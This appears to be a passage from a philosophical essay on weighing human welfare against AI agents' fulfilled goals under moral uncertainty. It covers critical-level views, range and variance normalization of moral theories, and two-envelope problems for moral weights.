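This is positive only if α is below 0.05, the value of fifty fulfilled desires. A defender of critical levels would probably set α much higher, since a human life can contain a million fulfilled desires. If α is 5 units, the effective level is 1 and creating the agents is worth −99 billion. Their value still determines the choice, but it now weighs overwhelmingly against creating them. Hedonism doesn't offset this negative value either, since no critical level applies to agents without welfare.

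A high critical level also has a drawback. Greaves explains in *Population axiology* that critical-level views imply the "Sadistic Conclusion", that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. With an effective level of 1, a billion agents whose frustrated goals leave them at −1 each would contribute −2 billion on the desire theory, while the trillion barely fulfilled agents would contribute −990 billion. Creating the billion frustrated agents would therefore be better, even though each would have a life that was bad for it.

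A low effective level implies something close to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better, much larger one in which every life is barely worth living. Many philosophers reject the Total View because it implies this. But someone who reasons by expected value can't avoid it just by having a low credence in the Total View. If their effective level is zero, they are committed to the "Effective Repugnant Conclusion", on which some enormous population of barely worthwhile lives ranks above the excellent one. If it is positive, the lives in the larger population must be slightly above that level, which is hardly an improvement when the level is close to zero.

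There is an equivalent for AI agents. If ten billion people each have a life worth 1,000 units on both theories, their total welfare is 10 trillion units. With a credence of 0.1 in the desire theory and an effective level of zero, a world without people would rank higher if it contained more than 100 quadrillion agents, each with one fulfilled goal.

Greaves and Ord accept that results like this might count against expected-value reasoning, but they find the effective version somewhat easier to believe than the original. They argue that most rival views count the excellent population as better by only a relatively modest amount, so a theory with far more at stake might reasonably outweigh them. This defence is less convincing for AI agents, because under hedonism a world with only unfeeling agents would have lost everything of value.

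## The same choice when each theory gets an equal say

Equal-say normalization rescales the theories so that they all have the same spread of values across the options. One theory can then have more influence than another only if it has higher credence. The human-anchored scale instead fixes the value of a good season for one person and lets the desire theory's stakes grow with the number of agents.

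Ted Lockhart proposed a rule of this kind in 2000 and called it the "principle of equity among moral theories". In any decision, each theory's best option gets the same value as every other theory's best option, and the worst options are matched in the same way. Lockhart made an exception for a theory on which all the options are equally good, since it has no gap between best and worst to adjust. He modelled the rule on elections, in which every qualified voter's ballot counts equally however strongly the voter feels.

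### Equalizing the range

Lockhart's rule, range normalization, divides each theory's values by the gap between its best and worst options. The gap depends on which options are available, so suppose the government can also do nothing, which has value 0 on both theories. The gap is then 1 million units on hedonism, where A is best, and 10 billion on the desire theory, where B is best.

| Option | Rescaled value on hedonism (credence 0.9) | Rescaled value on the desire theory (credence 0.1) | Expected value |
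|---|---|---|---|
| A: help the people | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.90001 |
| B: fulfil the agents' goals | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A is now ahead by nine to one, where on the human-anchored scale B was ahead by a thousand to one.

To see how the number of agents matters, let r be A's value divided by B's on the desire theory, which is 100 million / N. Once N is above 100 million, so that B is the best option on that theory, B wins when

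p > (1 − p) + p × r, or p > 1 / (2 − r).

On the human-anchored scale the condition is simply p > r.

| Number of agents | Credence B needs, human-anchored | Credence B needs, range |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 1 billion | 0.1 | 0.526 |
| 1 trillion | 0.0001 | 0.500 |
| 1 quadrillion | 0.0000001 | 0.500 |

So under the range rule, no number of agents can make B the better choice for someone who thinks hedonism more likely than not.

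The range rule produces the kind of extreme scale needed for A to outweigh the goals of a trillion agents. A's million seasons are worth 1 on hedonism and 0.0001 on the desire theory, a ratio of ten thousand to one. That ratio comes entirely from the size of the other programme, not from any judgement about bad backs.

The rule also gives no extra weight to the "hysterical" theories that a universal scale allows. If someone multiplies every value on the desire theory by a million, dividing by the range cancels that factor.

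### Equalizing the variance

The main alternative to the range is the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. Variance normalization divides each theory's values by their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance.

The values 1, 0 and 0 have a mean of 1/3, so their variance is

((2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)²) / 3 = 2/9,

and their standard deviation is about 0.471. The desire theory's values of 0.0001, 1 and 0 have almost exactly the same standard deviation. After the division, A is worth about 2.12 on hedonism and B about 2.12 on the desire theory. With the usual credences, A's expected value is 1.91 and B's is 0.21.

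B needs a credence of 0.500013 under this rule and 0.500025 under the other. The two figures are so close because the theories are nearly mirror images here, each with one option that stands out and two that are level or nearly level.

### Why variance?

Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected that Lockhart's choice of range normalization was arbitrary. Range normalization equalizes the gap between the best and worst options across theories, but one could instead equalize the gap between the best and the average, or use any other statistic.

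MacAskill and colleagues answer that the aim is to give equally likely theories an equal say, meaning equal influence over what someone should do, and that variance achieves this best. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) sets out their two arguments in full.

A theory on which every option is equally good has no influence on the choice, so one argument is that a theory's say could be measured by its distance from the nearest theory of that sort. If a theory's values are the coordinates of a point, hedonism in the standing case is the point (1, 0, 0). The nearest point with three equal coordinates is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is √(2/3), or about 0.816, away. With three options, this distance is always the standard deviation of the theory's values multiplied by √3, so equalizing the distances also equalizes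 the variances.

That argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one coordinate, the same reasoning supports the range rule. If distance is the sum of the differences in all coordinates, the reasoning supports a third rule, based on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously right for this purpose.

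Their other argument borrows the idea of voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election when nothing is known about how everyone else will vote. Suppose someone moves a sliver of credence to a theory, with no information about how the rest is divided. The chance that this reverses the ranking of two options is proportional to the difference in value between them on that theory. If it does reverse the ranking, the gain on that theory is also equal to the difference. The expected gain is therefore proportional to the difference squared. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared difference is twice the variance, so theories with equal variances gain equally from the extra credence. (Someone who counts only the chance of being decisive, and ignores the gain, ends up with the average difference between options instead.)

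MacAskill and colleagues also give an example against the range rule. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than saving 10 billion lives or worse than forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. A murderer is at the door, and she could save her family by lying. If the two theories' ranges of value are equal over all the options she might ever face, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. She then shouldn't lie, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

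Absolutism puts nearly every option at one of two levels, while the utilitarian theory has most options close together and a few extremely far out. Variance therefore gives absolutism a smaller range. How much smaller depends on how rare the extreme options are. Suppose half of all options are wrong on the absolutist theory, and one option in a million is at a utilitarian extreme, with the rest near zero. The utilitarian standard deviation is then 10 million lives, and a lie counts as much as losing 20 million. That is a thousandth of the figure under the range rule, but 1% of that is still 200,000 lives, so Sophie still can't lie to save a family of five. She could do so only if fewer than about one in 1.6 quadrillion options were extreme. The example shows that variance improves on the range rule, but not that it would let Sophie lie to save the family.

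If she considers only the two options in front of her, she should lie under either rule. Each theory ranks one option best and the other worst, so after rescaling, only the credences determine the choice.

### How the list of options changes the answer

Under equal-say rules, the ranking of A and B depends on what else the government could do. Under the variance rule, extra projects can shift the threshold even if nobody wants to choose them. In the table, each human project has the same values as A, each AI project has the same values as B, and an idle option is worth nothing on either theory.

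| Options added to A, B and doing nothing | Credence B needs, variance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| 9 human projects | 0.43 |
| Very many human projects | 0.41 |
| 9 AI projects | 0.57 |
| Very many AI projects | 0.59 |
| 199 human projects and 199 idle options | 0.09 |

With very many human projects, B and doing nothing both differ in value from the rest of the options on hedonism, but only B does on the desire theory. Hedonism's variance is therefore twice the desire theory's, and the rule shrinks hedonism's values by an extra factor of √2. The threshold becomes 1 / (1 + √2), or 0.41. Adding very many AI projects instead makes the desire theory's variance twice hedonism's and raises the threshold to 0.59.

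The last row is more troubling because it shows that an equal say doesn't rule out swamping. When B is one option among 401, and the others divide evenly between human projects and idle ones, the desire theory has a tiny variance, so the variance rule greatly scales up its values. B then wins at the original credence of 0.1. None of these additions affects the range rule, because none changes the best or worst value on either theory.

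MacAskill and colleagues reply to a version of this problem with a measure over options, which gives each option a weight so that the weights sum to 1. In their example, two theories have the following values, and a variance of 54 each:

| Option | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Suppose someone notices two trivially different ways of doing D. If both count as full options, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence for no good reason. If they instead share D's original weight of 1/4, the variances don't change.

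The same device works for the standing case if the human projects share A's third of the weight. B's threshold then stays at one half however many projects there are. But a different clinic for different people isn't just another way of doing A, and someone has to decide how much weight it gets. If B has less than about 0.3% of the total weight and the rest is divided evenly between human projects and idle options, B wins at a credence of 0.1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's most basic prior probabilities, meaning how likely each option was before any evidence. On some views of probability, these priors are just a psychological fact about the person, so the weight of the agents' welfare would depend partly on which programmes an official had originally expected to come across.

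Range normalization has its own version of the problem. If the government could also sabotage the agents, frustrating ten goals for each of the trillion, that option would be worth −10 billion on the desire theory and 0 on hedonism. Including it doubles the desire theory's range and so halves that theory's rescaled gap between A and B. Choosing B then requires a credence of two thirds in the desire theory. A government with a credence of 0.6 would choose B if sabotage is not on the list and A if it is, even though it has no intention of sabotaging anyone.

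This violates contraction consistency, the principle that removing options that aren't among the best shouldn't change which options are best. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own rule violates it too, and say it would be reasonable to find this a compelling objection, though they don't. People often defend the principle by arguing that anyone who breaks it can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, but MacAskill and colleagues doubt that this argument works. Another defence is that violations encourage tactical voting, but a theory, unlike a voter, can't misreport its ranking.

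Sepielli's complaint that Lockhart's principle can lead to dominated courses of action is harder to set aside, and the sabotage case shows how this happens. The government, still at 0.6, has chosen A over B because sabotage was possible. It now faces a second decision without any sabotage, between 2 million units for people and fulfilling goals worth 5 billion units on the desire theory. It chooses the goals. Its two choices can be compared with the opposite pair:

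| Pair of choices | Total on hedonism | Total on the desire theory |
|---|---|---|
| A, then the smaller set of goals | 1 million | 5.001 billion |
| B, then the larger human benefit | 2 million | 10.002 billion |

The government could have done better on both theories. It didn't because the exchange rate between them changed from one decision to the next.

### Large and small stakes

Under either rule, a billion agents have almost as much effect as a trillion. With the range rule and the usual credences, going from a billion to a trillion changes A's score from 0.91 to 0.90 and leaves B's at 0.1. The range rule preserves the difference between a billion and a trillion only when both are options in the same decision. If the government could help either a billion agents or a trillion, helping the billion would be worth a thousandth as much as helping the trillion on the desire theory.

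Conversely, the rules inflate small stakes. Sepielli (2006) had already objected, in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, that Lockhart's principle treats theories equally even when they have different amounts at stake. Suppose one programme gives each of a million people a unit of pleasure that they never wanted, and another fulfils a single goal of a single AI agent. The pleasure is worth a million units on hedonism and nothing on the desire theory, and the goal is worth 0.001 on the desire theory and nothing on hedonism. If the third option is to do nothing, both rules rescale the pleasure's value on hedonism and the goal's value on the desire theory to the same number. Under these rules, someone with credence 0.51 in the desire theory should therefore fulfil the goal. On the human-anchored scale, the pleasure has nearly a billion times the goal's expected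 value.

The inflation can also favour people. If A were instead a moment of faint pleasure for one person, worth 0.0001 units, hedonism's best option would still have a rescaled value of 1, so at the usual credences A would beat B by nine to one. A would win even at a credence of 0.49 in the desire theory, against ten trillion fulfilled goals. If A gave no pleasure, hedonism would be indifferent and B would win at any credence in the desire theory above zero. So hedonism's influence stays constant as its stakes shrink, and disappears only when they reach zero.

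In the standing case, the rule would still have chosen A if the choice had affected one person instead of a million, and had only made that person's afternoon slightly nicer. A's victory should therefore be less reassuring than many people will find it.

### Narrow and broad option sets

These results come from narrow rules, which equalize the spread of each theory's values across the options in one decision. A broad rule equalizes the spread across all the options someone might face, then keeps each theory's unit of value fixed from one decision to the next. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would average the range or variance over possible decisions, weighting each decision by the prior probability of facing it.

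Suppose that on average a decision has a range of 1 million units on hedonism and 10 billion on the desire theory, as the standing case does. With those figures as the fixed units, the threshold depends heavily on the number of agents again:

| Number of agents | Value of B on the desire theory, rescaled | Credence B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 quadrillion | 1,000 | 0.001 |

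At a credence of 0.1, B wins above about 9 trillion agents, so swamping occurs again, but only for populations well above the scale's normal range. A narrow rule avoids swamping because its unit, unlike a broad rule's, varies with the population, which Greaves and Ord's condition excludes. Greaves and Ord say that equal-say rules make swamping considerably harder but that it can still occur under some of them, depending on details of this kind.

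In return, a broad rule avoids the oddities above. The single AI goal is worth a ten-trillionth on the rescaled desire theory, so it no longer competes with pleasure for a million people. Sabotage doesn't change the exchange rate, and the government never makes the dominated pair of choices.

It is hard to know what a normal decision looks like. If there were a 1% prior chance of a decision involving a quintillion agents, that alone would add 100 trillion units to the desire theory's average range. A trillion agents would then carry little weight, and B would need a credence of about 0.9999 in the standing case. If there is no limit on the number of agents, the desire theory has no best possible option, and its range over all possible options is undefined. Its variance can still be finite if very large populations are improbable enough, which roughly requires the chance of facing N or more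 agents to fall faster than 1/N².

The philosophers who developed variance normalization haven't settled on one version. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, tentatively chose the broad one. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also prefer it, partly because it lets some decisions matter more on one theory than on another, and partly because narrow rules can give cyclical advice. Their example has three theories:

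| Option | First theory (credence 0.4) | Second theory (credence 0.3) | Third theory (credence 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, a narrow rule picks the one with more credence behind it. It therefore picks Y over X and Z over Y, with credence 0.7 behind each choice, but X over Z, with credence 0.6.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer the narrow version in their book, though they say they aren't confident. One practical reason is that people can usually list the options in front of them but have little idea where those options fall among everything they could conceivably do.

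The other reason concerns theories on which many values can't be compared. Suppose someone is 99.99% sure of utilitarianism and gives the rest of their credence to a view on which one person's welfare can never be compared with another's. They can either save a hundred lives or prevent a headache for somebody else. To include the second view in the calculation, they have to fill in the missing comparisons with numbers. If any numbers are allowed, some would make the headache worth a trillion times more than the lives, enough for the 0.01% credence to favor preventing the headache. A narrow variance rule prevents this by scaling every way of filling in the numbers to the same spread.

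### Incomparable theories

MacAskill and colleagues don't think equal-say rules measure how much is at stake. They argue that we owe fairness to people and can't be unfair to a theory. If little is at stake in a decision according to hedonism, an accurate scale should reflect that.

Their example, which compares a version of utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all creatures, shows what goes wrong otherwise. If the best world contains 100 humans and 800 animals, the range rule gives it a value of 100 on both views. The 100 humans alone are worth 100 on the first view and 20 on the second. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as previously thought. In the standing case, someone who starts counting AI goals would have to conclude that a person's good season matters a ten-thousandth as much.

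Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think equal say is for theories that have no common scale, because any fixed matching between such theories favors one of them. If someone matches the Total and Average Views in a world with one inhabitant, the Total View decides nearly every real choice about population. If they match them in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, the Average View does. Rescaling both views to the same spread avoids favoring either. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also mention using equal say to override a scale that someone accepts as accurate, because that scale would let a high-stakes theory dominate.

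Whether equal say applies to the standing case therefore depends on how hedonism and the desire theory are related. Someone like Abel, who knows how pleasure and fulfilled desires would trade off if both counted, already has an exchange rate and doesn't need the rule, but someone like Beth, who thinks the two would be incomparable, does.

Even then, the people's position is less secure than the first table suggests. Here it matters a great deal whether the 0.9 credence goes to hedonism or to a desire theory that excludes unfeeling agents, although it made no difference on the human-anchored scale. The two desire theories share an account of welfare, so they are comparable, and MacAskill and colleagues say that comparable theories should be rescaled as a group.

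Suppose someone has credence 0.09 in hedonism, 0.81 in the desire theory for people only, and 0.1 in the one that counts AI goals. If the range rule treats the two desire theories as a group, their common range is 10 billion units. A's million units then come to 0.0001 on each of them, and its expected value is

0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.0901.

B's is 0.1, so B wins, even though 90% of this person's credence is in theories on which the agents' goals count for nothing.

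## Elephants, chickens and aliens: whose welfare sets the unit

The human-anchored scale holds the value of a person's good season fixed and lets the value of an AI goal vary. We could just as easily do the reverse. If someone is unsure how the two values compare, the two scales can lead to opposite choices. This problem is already familiar from work on animal welfare.

### Two elephants and a human

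Brian Tomasik describes the difficulty in *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. Two elephants and a human are about to suffer the same temporary pain. One button spares the human, another spares both elephants, and there is time to press only one. Suppose an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. (The figure is out of date, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.)

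If someone gives credence ½ to the view that every animal's pain counts equally and ½ to the view that it counts in proportion to the animal's number of neurons, then sparing the elephants is worth either twice or half as much as sparing the human. Its expected value in human units is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. But sparing the human is likewise worth either half or twice as much as sparing the elephants, so its expected value in elephant units is also 1.25. Each option seems better than the other when its value is measured in the other's units.

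The puzzle is named after a case in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and someone picks one at random. The other envelope contains either double or half as much, so it seems to be worth 1.25 times as much, but the same reasoning would apply whichever envelope they picked. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, traces one version of the mistake to a unit that changes size. If the envelopes contain $50 and $100, "the amount in my envelope" means $50 when switching would double it and $100 when switching would halve it, so the possible gain and loss are both $50.

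Ackermans proves, roughly, that a changing unit is safe to use if its expected value is the same in each of the cases being compared. The combined amount in the two envelopes meets this condition. Each envelope contains either a third or two thirds of that amount, which averages to a half, so there is no reason to switch.

By the same test, human pain is a safe unit if it matters equally on both views about neurons, and so is elephant pain if it matters equally on both. They can't both pass, because the two views disagree about how much elephant pain matters relative to human pain.

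Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, ran into this problem in 2018. The earlier calculation, which gave a chicken's interests 0.5% of the weight of a human's, was Karnofsky's example and held the value of a human life fixed. With the value of a chicken's life fixed instead, a human life is worth at most 100 chicken lives if chickens matter at least 1% as much as people, and an astronomical number if they hardly matter at all. Even a 10% credence that they hardly matter then has almost the same effect as certainty. Karnofsky found human units more intuitive, since there seems to be more at stake in the world if animals count, but had no principle for choosing them.

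### A thousandth or a billionth

In the running example, an AI goal is worth a thousandth of a good season. Suppose a convinced desire theorist now considers a thousandth and a billionth equally likely.

| Held fixed at 1 | If a goal is worth a thousandth of a season | If a goal is worth a billionth of a season | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The season | Goal worth 0.001 | Goal worth 0.000000001 | Goal worth about 0.0005 |
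| The goal | Season worth 1,000 | Season worth 1 billion | Season worth about 500 million |

One season is worth about 2,000 goals in human units and about 500 million goals in goal units. Option B fulfils 10 million goals for every season that option A provides, so B is 5,000 times as good as A in human units, but A is 50 times as good as B in goal units.

The two answers differ because the largest number dominates an average, and turning a ratio upside down changes which number is largest. In the first row, the thousandth supplies nearly the whole average and the billionth adds almost nothing. In the second row, the billion supplies nearly all of it. In general, if a positive quantity X could take more than one value, the average of 1/X is greater than 1 divided by the average of X. (Mathematicians know this as a case of Jensen's inequality.)

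A fuller table makes the disagreement easier to judge. *Multiplier arguments are often flawed*, a 2024 essay on animal welfare, recommends working out the values under each credible theory instead of starting from the favourable one. Take the season's value under the "thousandth" hypothesis as 1:

| | Season, if a thousandth | Season, if a billionth | Goal, if a thousandth | Goal, if a billionth |
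|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human units | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000001 |
| Goal units | 1 | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.001 |

On the first row, finding out that AI goals are nearly worthless would not change the value of human benefits, while on the second it would make them a million times more important. Once someone has chosen a row, they can average the value of the seasons and the goals separately and divide one average by the other. They will get the same exchange rate whichever unit they report it in.

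Taking a geometric mean avoids having to choose whether to hold the value of a season or of a goal fixed. The geometric mean of a thousandth and a billionth is a millionth, so a season is worth a million goals either way, and B is ten times as good as A. But *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, by Michael St. Jules, rejects a proposal of this kind because it does not maximise expected value. The method also fails if one of the values is zero.

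Goal units also fail when a goal might be worth nothing. If someone has a 1% credence that a season is worth x goals, that possibility adds 0.01 × x goals to the season's expected value. This amount grows without limit as the goals become less valuable, and if they might have no value, the season's expected value in goals is infinite or undefined. This would be a problem even for someone 99.99% sure of the desire theory, and in the standing case, 0.9 of the credence is in hedonism.

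Human units still work, because the season is good on both theories. With the usual credence of 0.1 in the desire theory, replacing 0.001 with the average of 0.0005 only raises the threshold from 1 billion agents to 2 billion. But as St. Jules notes, human units would fail in the same way for anyone who thought the human benefit might be worth nothing.

### Knowing value from one's own case

St. Jules also gives a positive argument for human units, which is that people know how much welfare matters from having it. A burn is as bad as it feels, whatever the correct explanation of pain is. Learning that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion shouldn't make anyone think their headaches are 14% less bad. Theories of pain try to explain something people already know, and the open question is how much pain other creatures have. St. Jules compares this to discovering that ice is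 water, which means the world has more water than people thought but doesn't change the water in a glass.

Derek Shiller, whom St. Jules credits with part of this idea, uses it to defend Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much welfare farmed animals can have. Shiller calls the general difficulty the "pinning problem", which arises when someone names an unknown quantity and uses it as a unit without noticing that the name could refer to different amounts. Shiller thinks introspection fixes the unit for human welfare, because a pricked finger feels the way it does no matter how pain depends on neurons. Zero is also fixed, because it stands for not existing as a subject of welfare, and two fixed points are enough for a scale. Any discovery about the ratio between human and chicken welfare then changes the estimate for chickens.

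Pleasure and pain suit this argument well because people feel them. Fulfilled desires fit it less easily, because a desire can be fulfilled without the person knowing. In Parfit's example, someone wants a stranger to recover and never learns that the stranger did. But people have some idea of how strongly they want things, and on most desire theories a desire's strength determines its value.

Suppose a convinced desire theorist knows how much someone wanted to lift their grandchild, but not whether an agent's goal is equally strong or only a millionth as strong. This is like being unsure how much pain a chicken feels. The uncertainty is about the agent, and 2,000 goals per season is the right exchange rate.

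### The alien's calculation

An intelligent alien could use the same argument. Suppose people and aliens agree that alien suffering is equally likely to matter twice or half as much as human suffering. If each species holds the value of its own suffering fixed, each will value the other's suffering 1.25 times as much as its own, and so give priority to the other.

St. Jules accepts this result. Neither species knows what the other's suffering is like, so they have different evidence and perhaps slightly different concepts of suffering. On this view, their disagreement is no more objectionable than one between a hedonist and a desire theorist.

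One critic finds it absurd and offers a rescue case. A human and an alien drift away from their ships in opposite directions, and their two companions can save only one of them. Both companions think moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons. Each gives a 50% chance that the other species has the same number as their own, a 25% chance that it has a tenth as many, and a 25% chance that it has ten times as many. The stranger's expected weight is then

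0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.025,

so the human wants to save the alien and the alien wants to save the human. The critic thinks they should notice the symmetry and save whoever is closer.

Shiller replies with a bet that costs $1 and pays 10 cents, $1 or $10 with the same probabilities. Most people would take it, and it is hard to see why they should change their minds if the payout depended on alien neurons. Shiller adds that the companions learn something when they hear each other's estimates, because reaching the same conclusion may be a sign that their brains are alike.

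A chicken presumably can't do the alien's calculation, but an AI agent might be able to. With equal credence in weights of a thousandth and a billionth, an agent that held the value of its own goals fixed would prefer option A by 50 to 1. The human desire theorist would prefer option B by 5,000 to 1, so each would favour the option that benefits the other. The case for human units gives a reason to side with the human here, since an agent that feels nothing has no experience with which to fix the unit. That reason is slightly awkward for a desire theorist, who has already agreed that the agent's goals count without any experience.

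### Predictable losses

A more serious objection is that using one's own experience as the unit of value leads to foreseeable losses. Suppose someone has lost all memory of pleasure and pain and doesn't yet know what human or alien experience is like. They have no reason to favour either species, so they accept a penny to help humans instead of aliens. Then their human experience returns. Whatever it is like, they take it as their unit, value the alien's at 1.25, and pay two pennies to switch back to helping aliens, which leaves them predictably a penny worse off.

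A comment on St. Jules's essay gives a more realistic version with two charity researchers. They agree that bed nets are equally likely to be twice as good as deworming pills or half as good. One studies nets, learns how good they are, and concludes by the same arithmetic that pills are better in expectation. The other studies pills and comes to prefer nets. Both then switch fields, even though each is 10% more effective in the field they already know.

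St. Jules replies that the researchers could agree to stay where they are, and compares them to people who discover that they prefer apples or oranges and keep paying to swap. The critic answers that people with different tastes want different things, whereas the researchers have the same aim and differ only in their evidence. St. Jules also points out that people are never in the position of the person without memories, because they have experiences before they have theories about them.

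A Bayesian can also reply that there is no predictable loss, because finding out what nets are worth changes the odds. Suppose either nets are worth 10 and pills 20, or nets are worth 20 and pills 10. A researcher who finds that nets are worth 10 should switch to pills, but one who finds that they are worth 20 should stay with nets. Shiller makes the same point about aliens. People would need unusual starting probabilities to keep thinking that double and half are equally likely whatever their own experience turns out to be. Those probabilities might already favour the alien, for example, in which case the original indifference was a mistake.

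This reply requires an opinion, formed before having any experience, about how intense experience was likely to be. Probably no one has such an opinion, and it probably wouldn't mean much if they did. Another comment on the essay imagines an unfeeling robot that works out that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe. The robot learns nothing from then being told that a stubbed toe is worth minus one unit.

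According to the comment, theories of welfare are in the robot's position, because they predict only ratios. Neither the theories nor introspection can settle how much human welfare there is on one theory compared with another. If two hypotheses differ only about chickens, it is natural to assume that human welfare is the same on both. But if one theory makes welfare proportional to the number of neurons and another makes it proportional to the square of that number, human welfare itself might be much greater on the second.

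The same test helps with AI goals. If the "thousandth" and "billionth" hypotheses differ only in what they imply about machines, there is no reason for the value of a good season to differ between them.

### Where the argument stops

St. Jules and Shiller both defend human units only for uncertainty about facts. Shiller assumes hedonism throughout and leaves open what neurons and behaviour indicate about pleasure and pain. St. Jules compares theories of unpleasantness with one another, and theories of desire with one another, but treats the choice between hedonism and desire theories as a moral question.

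Tomasik makes a similar distinction. If pleasure just is the firing of certain neurons, and nobody has counted them in elephants yet, taking an expected value is fine. If the uncertainty is between two moral views, the answer depends on how their numbers are scaled, as it did with the Total and Average Views. In the elephant case, the expected values are 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants. Multiplying the neuron-weighting view's numbers by 1,000 changes them to 500.5 and 251, which favors the human instead.

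This limit matters a great deal in the standing case. A desire theorist who is unsure how strong the agents' goals are can average a thousandth and a billionth, but one who is unsure what makes a desire valuable needs some other justification for the average of 0.0005. The argument doesn't cover the step from hedonism to the desire theory at all. The person with the bad back can know by introspection how much they enjoyed the season and how badly they wanted the things they did, but not whether the enjoyment, if only pleasure counts, is worth as much as the fulfilled desires would be if only desires count.

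This is why St. Jules treats pleasure and preference as separate reference points and leaves something like a moral parliament to settle between them. In the standing case, both reference points led to the same recommendation even when the comparison between them was uncertain by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. With a trillion agents, the recommendations differ only if that uncertainty exceeds a factor of about 2,200 in either direction. Someone like Beth, who thinks there is no exchange rate, can't do this calculation.

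### Reasons that two theories share

Shiller thinks some moral theories can share a scale even though they disagree about what is valuable. Suppose "hedonism+" agrees with hedonism about pleasure and pain but also counts personal autonomy as a good. If both theories value pleasure for exactly the same reasons, we can reasonably give pleasure the same value on each. We can then work out the value of autonomy from how much pleasure a believer in hedonism+ would give up for it.

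Hedonism and the desire theory don't meet this condition, because they give different reasons for thinking the season was good, even when someone wants to enjoy themselves and does.

A chain of comparisons might still connect hedonism and the desire theory. If hedonism+ included fulfilled desires instead of autonomy, it would share its reasons for valuing pleasure with hedonism and its reasons for valuing fulfilled desires with the desire theory, so it could be matched to each in turn. This is the third theory that Abel used to compare pleasure and accomplishment, and Shiller's condition explains why the method might work.

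The chain doesn't set a single exchange rate, because the middle theory has a version for every way of weighing pleasure against fulfilled desires. With a trillion agents, A wins only if fulfilled desires make up less than about a 1,100th of the season's value on the middle theory. Few people who think desires matter at all would give them so little weight.

The philosopher Stefan Riedener, whose work St. Jules discusses, offers another way to justify a match. He argues that people shouldn't assume, without some explanation, that they have radically misjudged how strong their everyday reasons are. People have an everyday reason to help someone with a bad back, so a hedonist who converts to the desire theory should think that helping matters roughly as much as before. That supports giving the season one unit on both theories.

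St. Jules has doubts about matches of this kind when one theory treats as fundamental what another treats as a mere measure or consequence. Hedonism and desire theory differ in a similar way. To a hedonist, getting what one wants is a common source of pleasure, and valuing it for its own sake confuses the source with the good. A desire theorist might think that pleasure is only a common result of getting what one wants, and that the hedonist has mistaken it for the thing that matters. Each can explain how the other went wrong, and under Riedener's principle a large revision requires such an explanation.

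### People and machines

Even someone who settled on one theory of welfare would have trouble comparing people with machines. Fischer and Sebo (2023) illustrate the problem in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons* with a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose an elephant's welfare can vary between −0.9 and 0.9 and an ant's between −0.009 and 0.009. An elephant that is 10% as badly off as it could be is at −0.09, while an ant that is 50% as badly off as it could be is only at −0.0045. The elephant is worse off, but the comparison requires knowing both ranges, which nobody can observe directly.

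Researchers estimate animals' welfare ranges from behaviour and anatomy. This makes some sense because animals share an evolutionary history and have nervous systems that work in broadly similar ways. A machine's states might have different origins, structures and functions, so the same amount of information processing might not indicate as much welfare in a machine as in an animal. Shiller warns against simply extending Rethink Priorities' method to non-biological systems, and is cautious even about distant species. Play, for instance, may be better evidence of welfare in chickens than in fruit flies.

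Persistence is one sign of strong desire that might not carry over from animals to software agents. A rat that keeps pressing a lever despite electric shocks probably wants the food a lot. A software agent might retry a failed task 500 times because a developer set the limit at 500.

Fischer and Sebo are still cautiously optimistic. People once doubted that welfare could be compared even between two humans, and researchers have since found methods that are good enough for many purposes. AI systems may eventually give trustworthy reports about themselves, which ants can't do. And if welfare depends on motivation instead of experience, some of what determines it might be directly observable. That would help with option B, since we can often check whether an agent has achieved its goal, though not how much the goal was worth to it.

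Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. Fischer and Sebo say that someone choosing whether to save an elephant or an ant from a burning house doesn't need exact figures. The standing case also leaves plenty of room for error, because with a trillion agents B wins unless each goal is worth at least a thousand times less than assumed. If every goal is worth a billionth of a season, B is worth only 1,000 units at the usual credence, against A's million. But someone unsure whether a goal is worth a thousandth or a billionth of a season would have to be more than 99.9% confident in the billionth to choose A on these grounds.

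That much confidence is hard to justify with so little evidence about machines, so ignorance about the agents works in their favour when welfare is measured in human units. Karnofsky raises an objection to similar reasoning about animals. Some people give animals no weight because they distrust explicit estimates based mostly on ignorance, and answering them by averaging over such estimates assumes the method they reject.

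## Parfit's addict and the agent with a million goals

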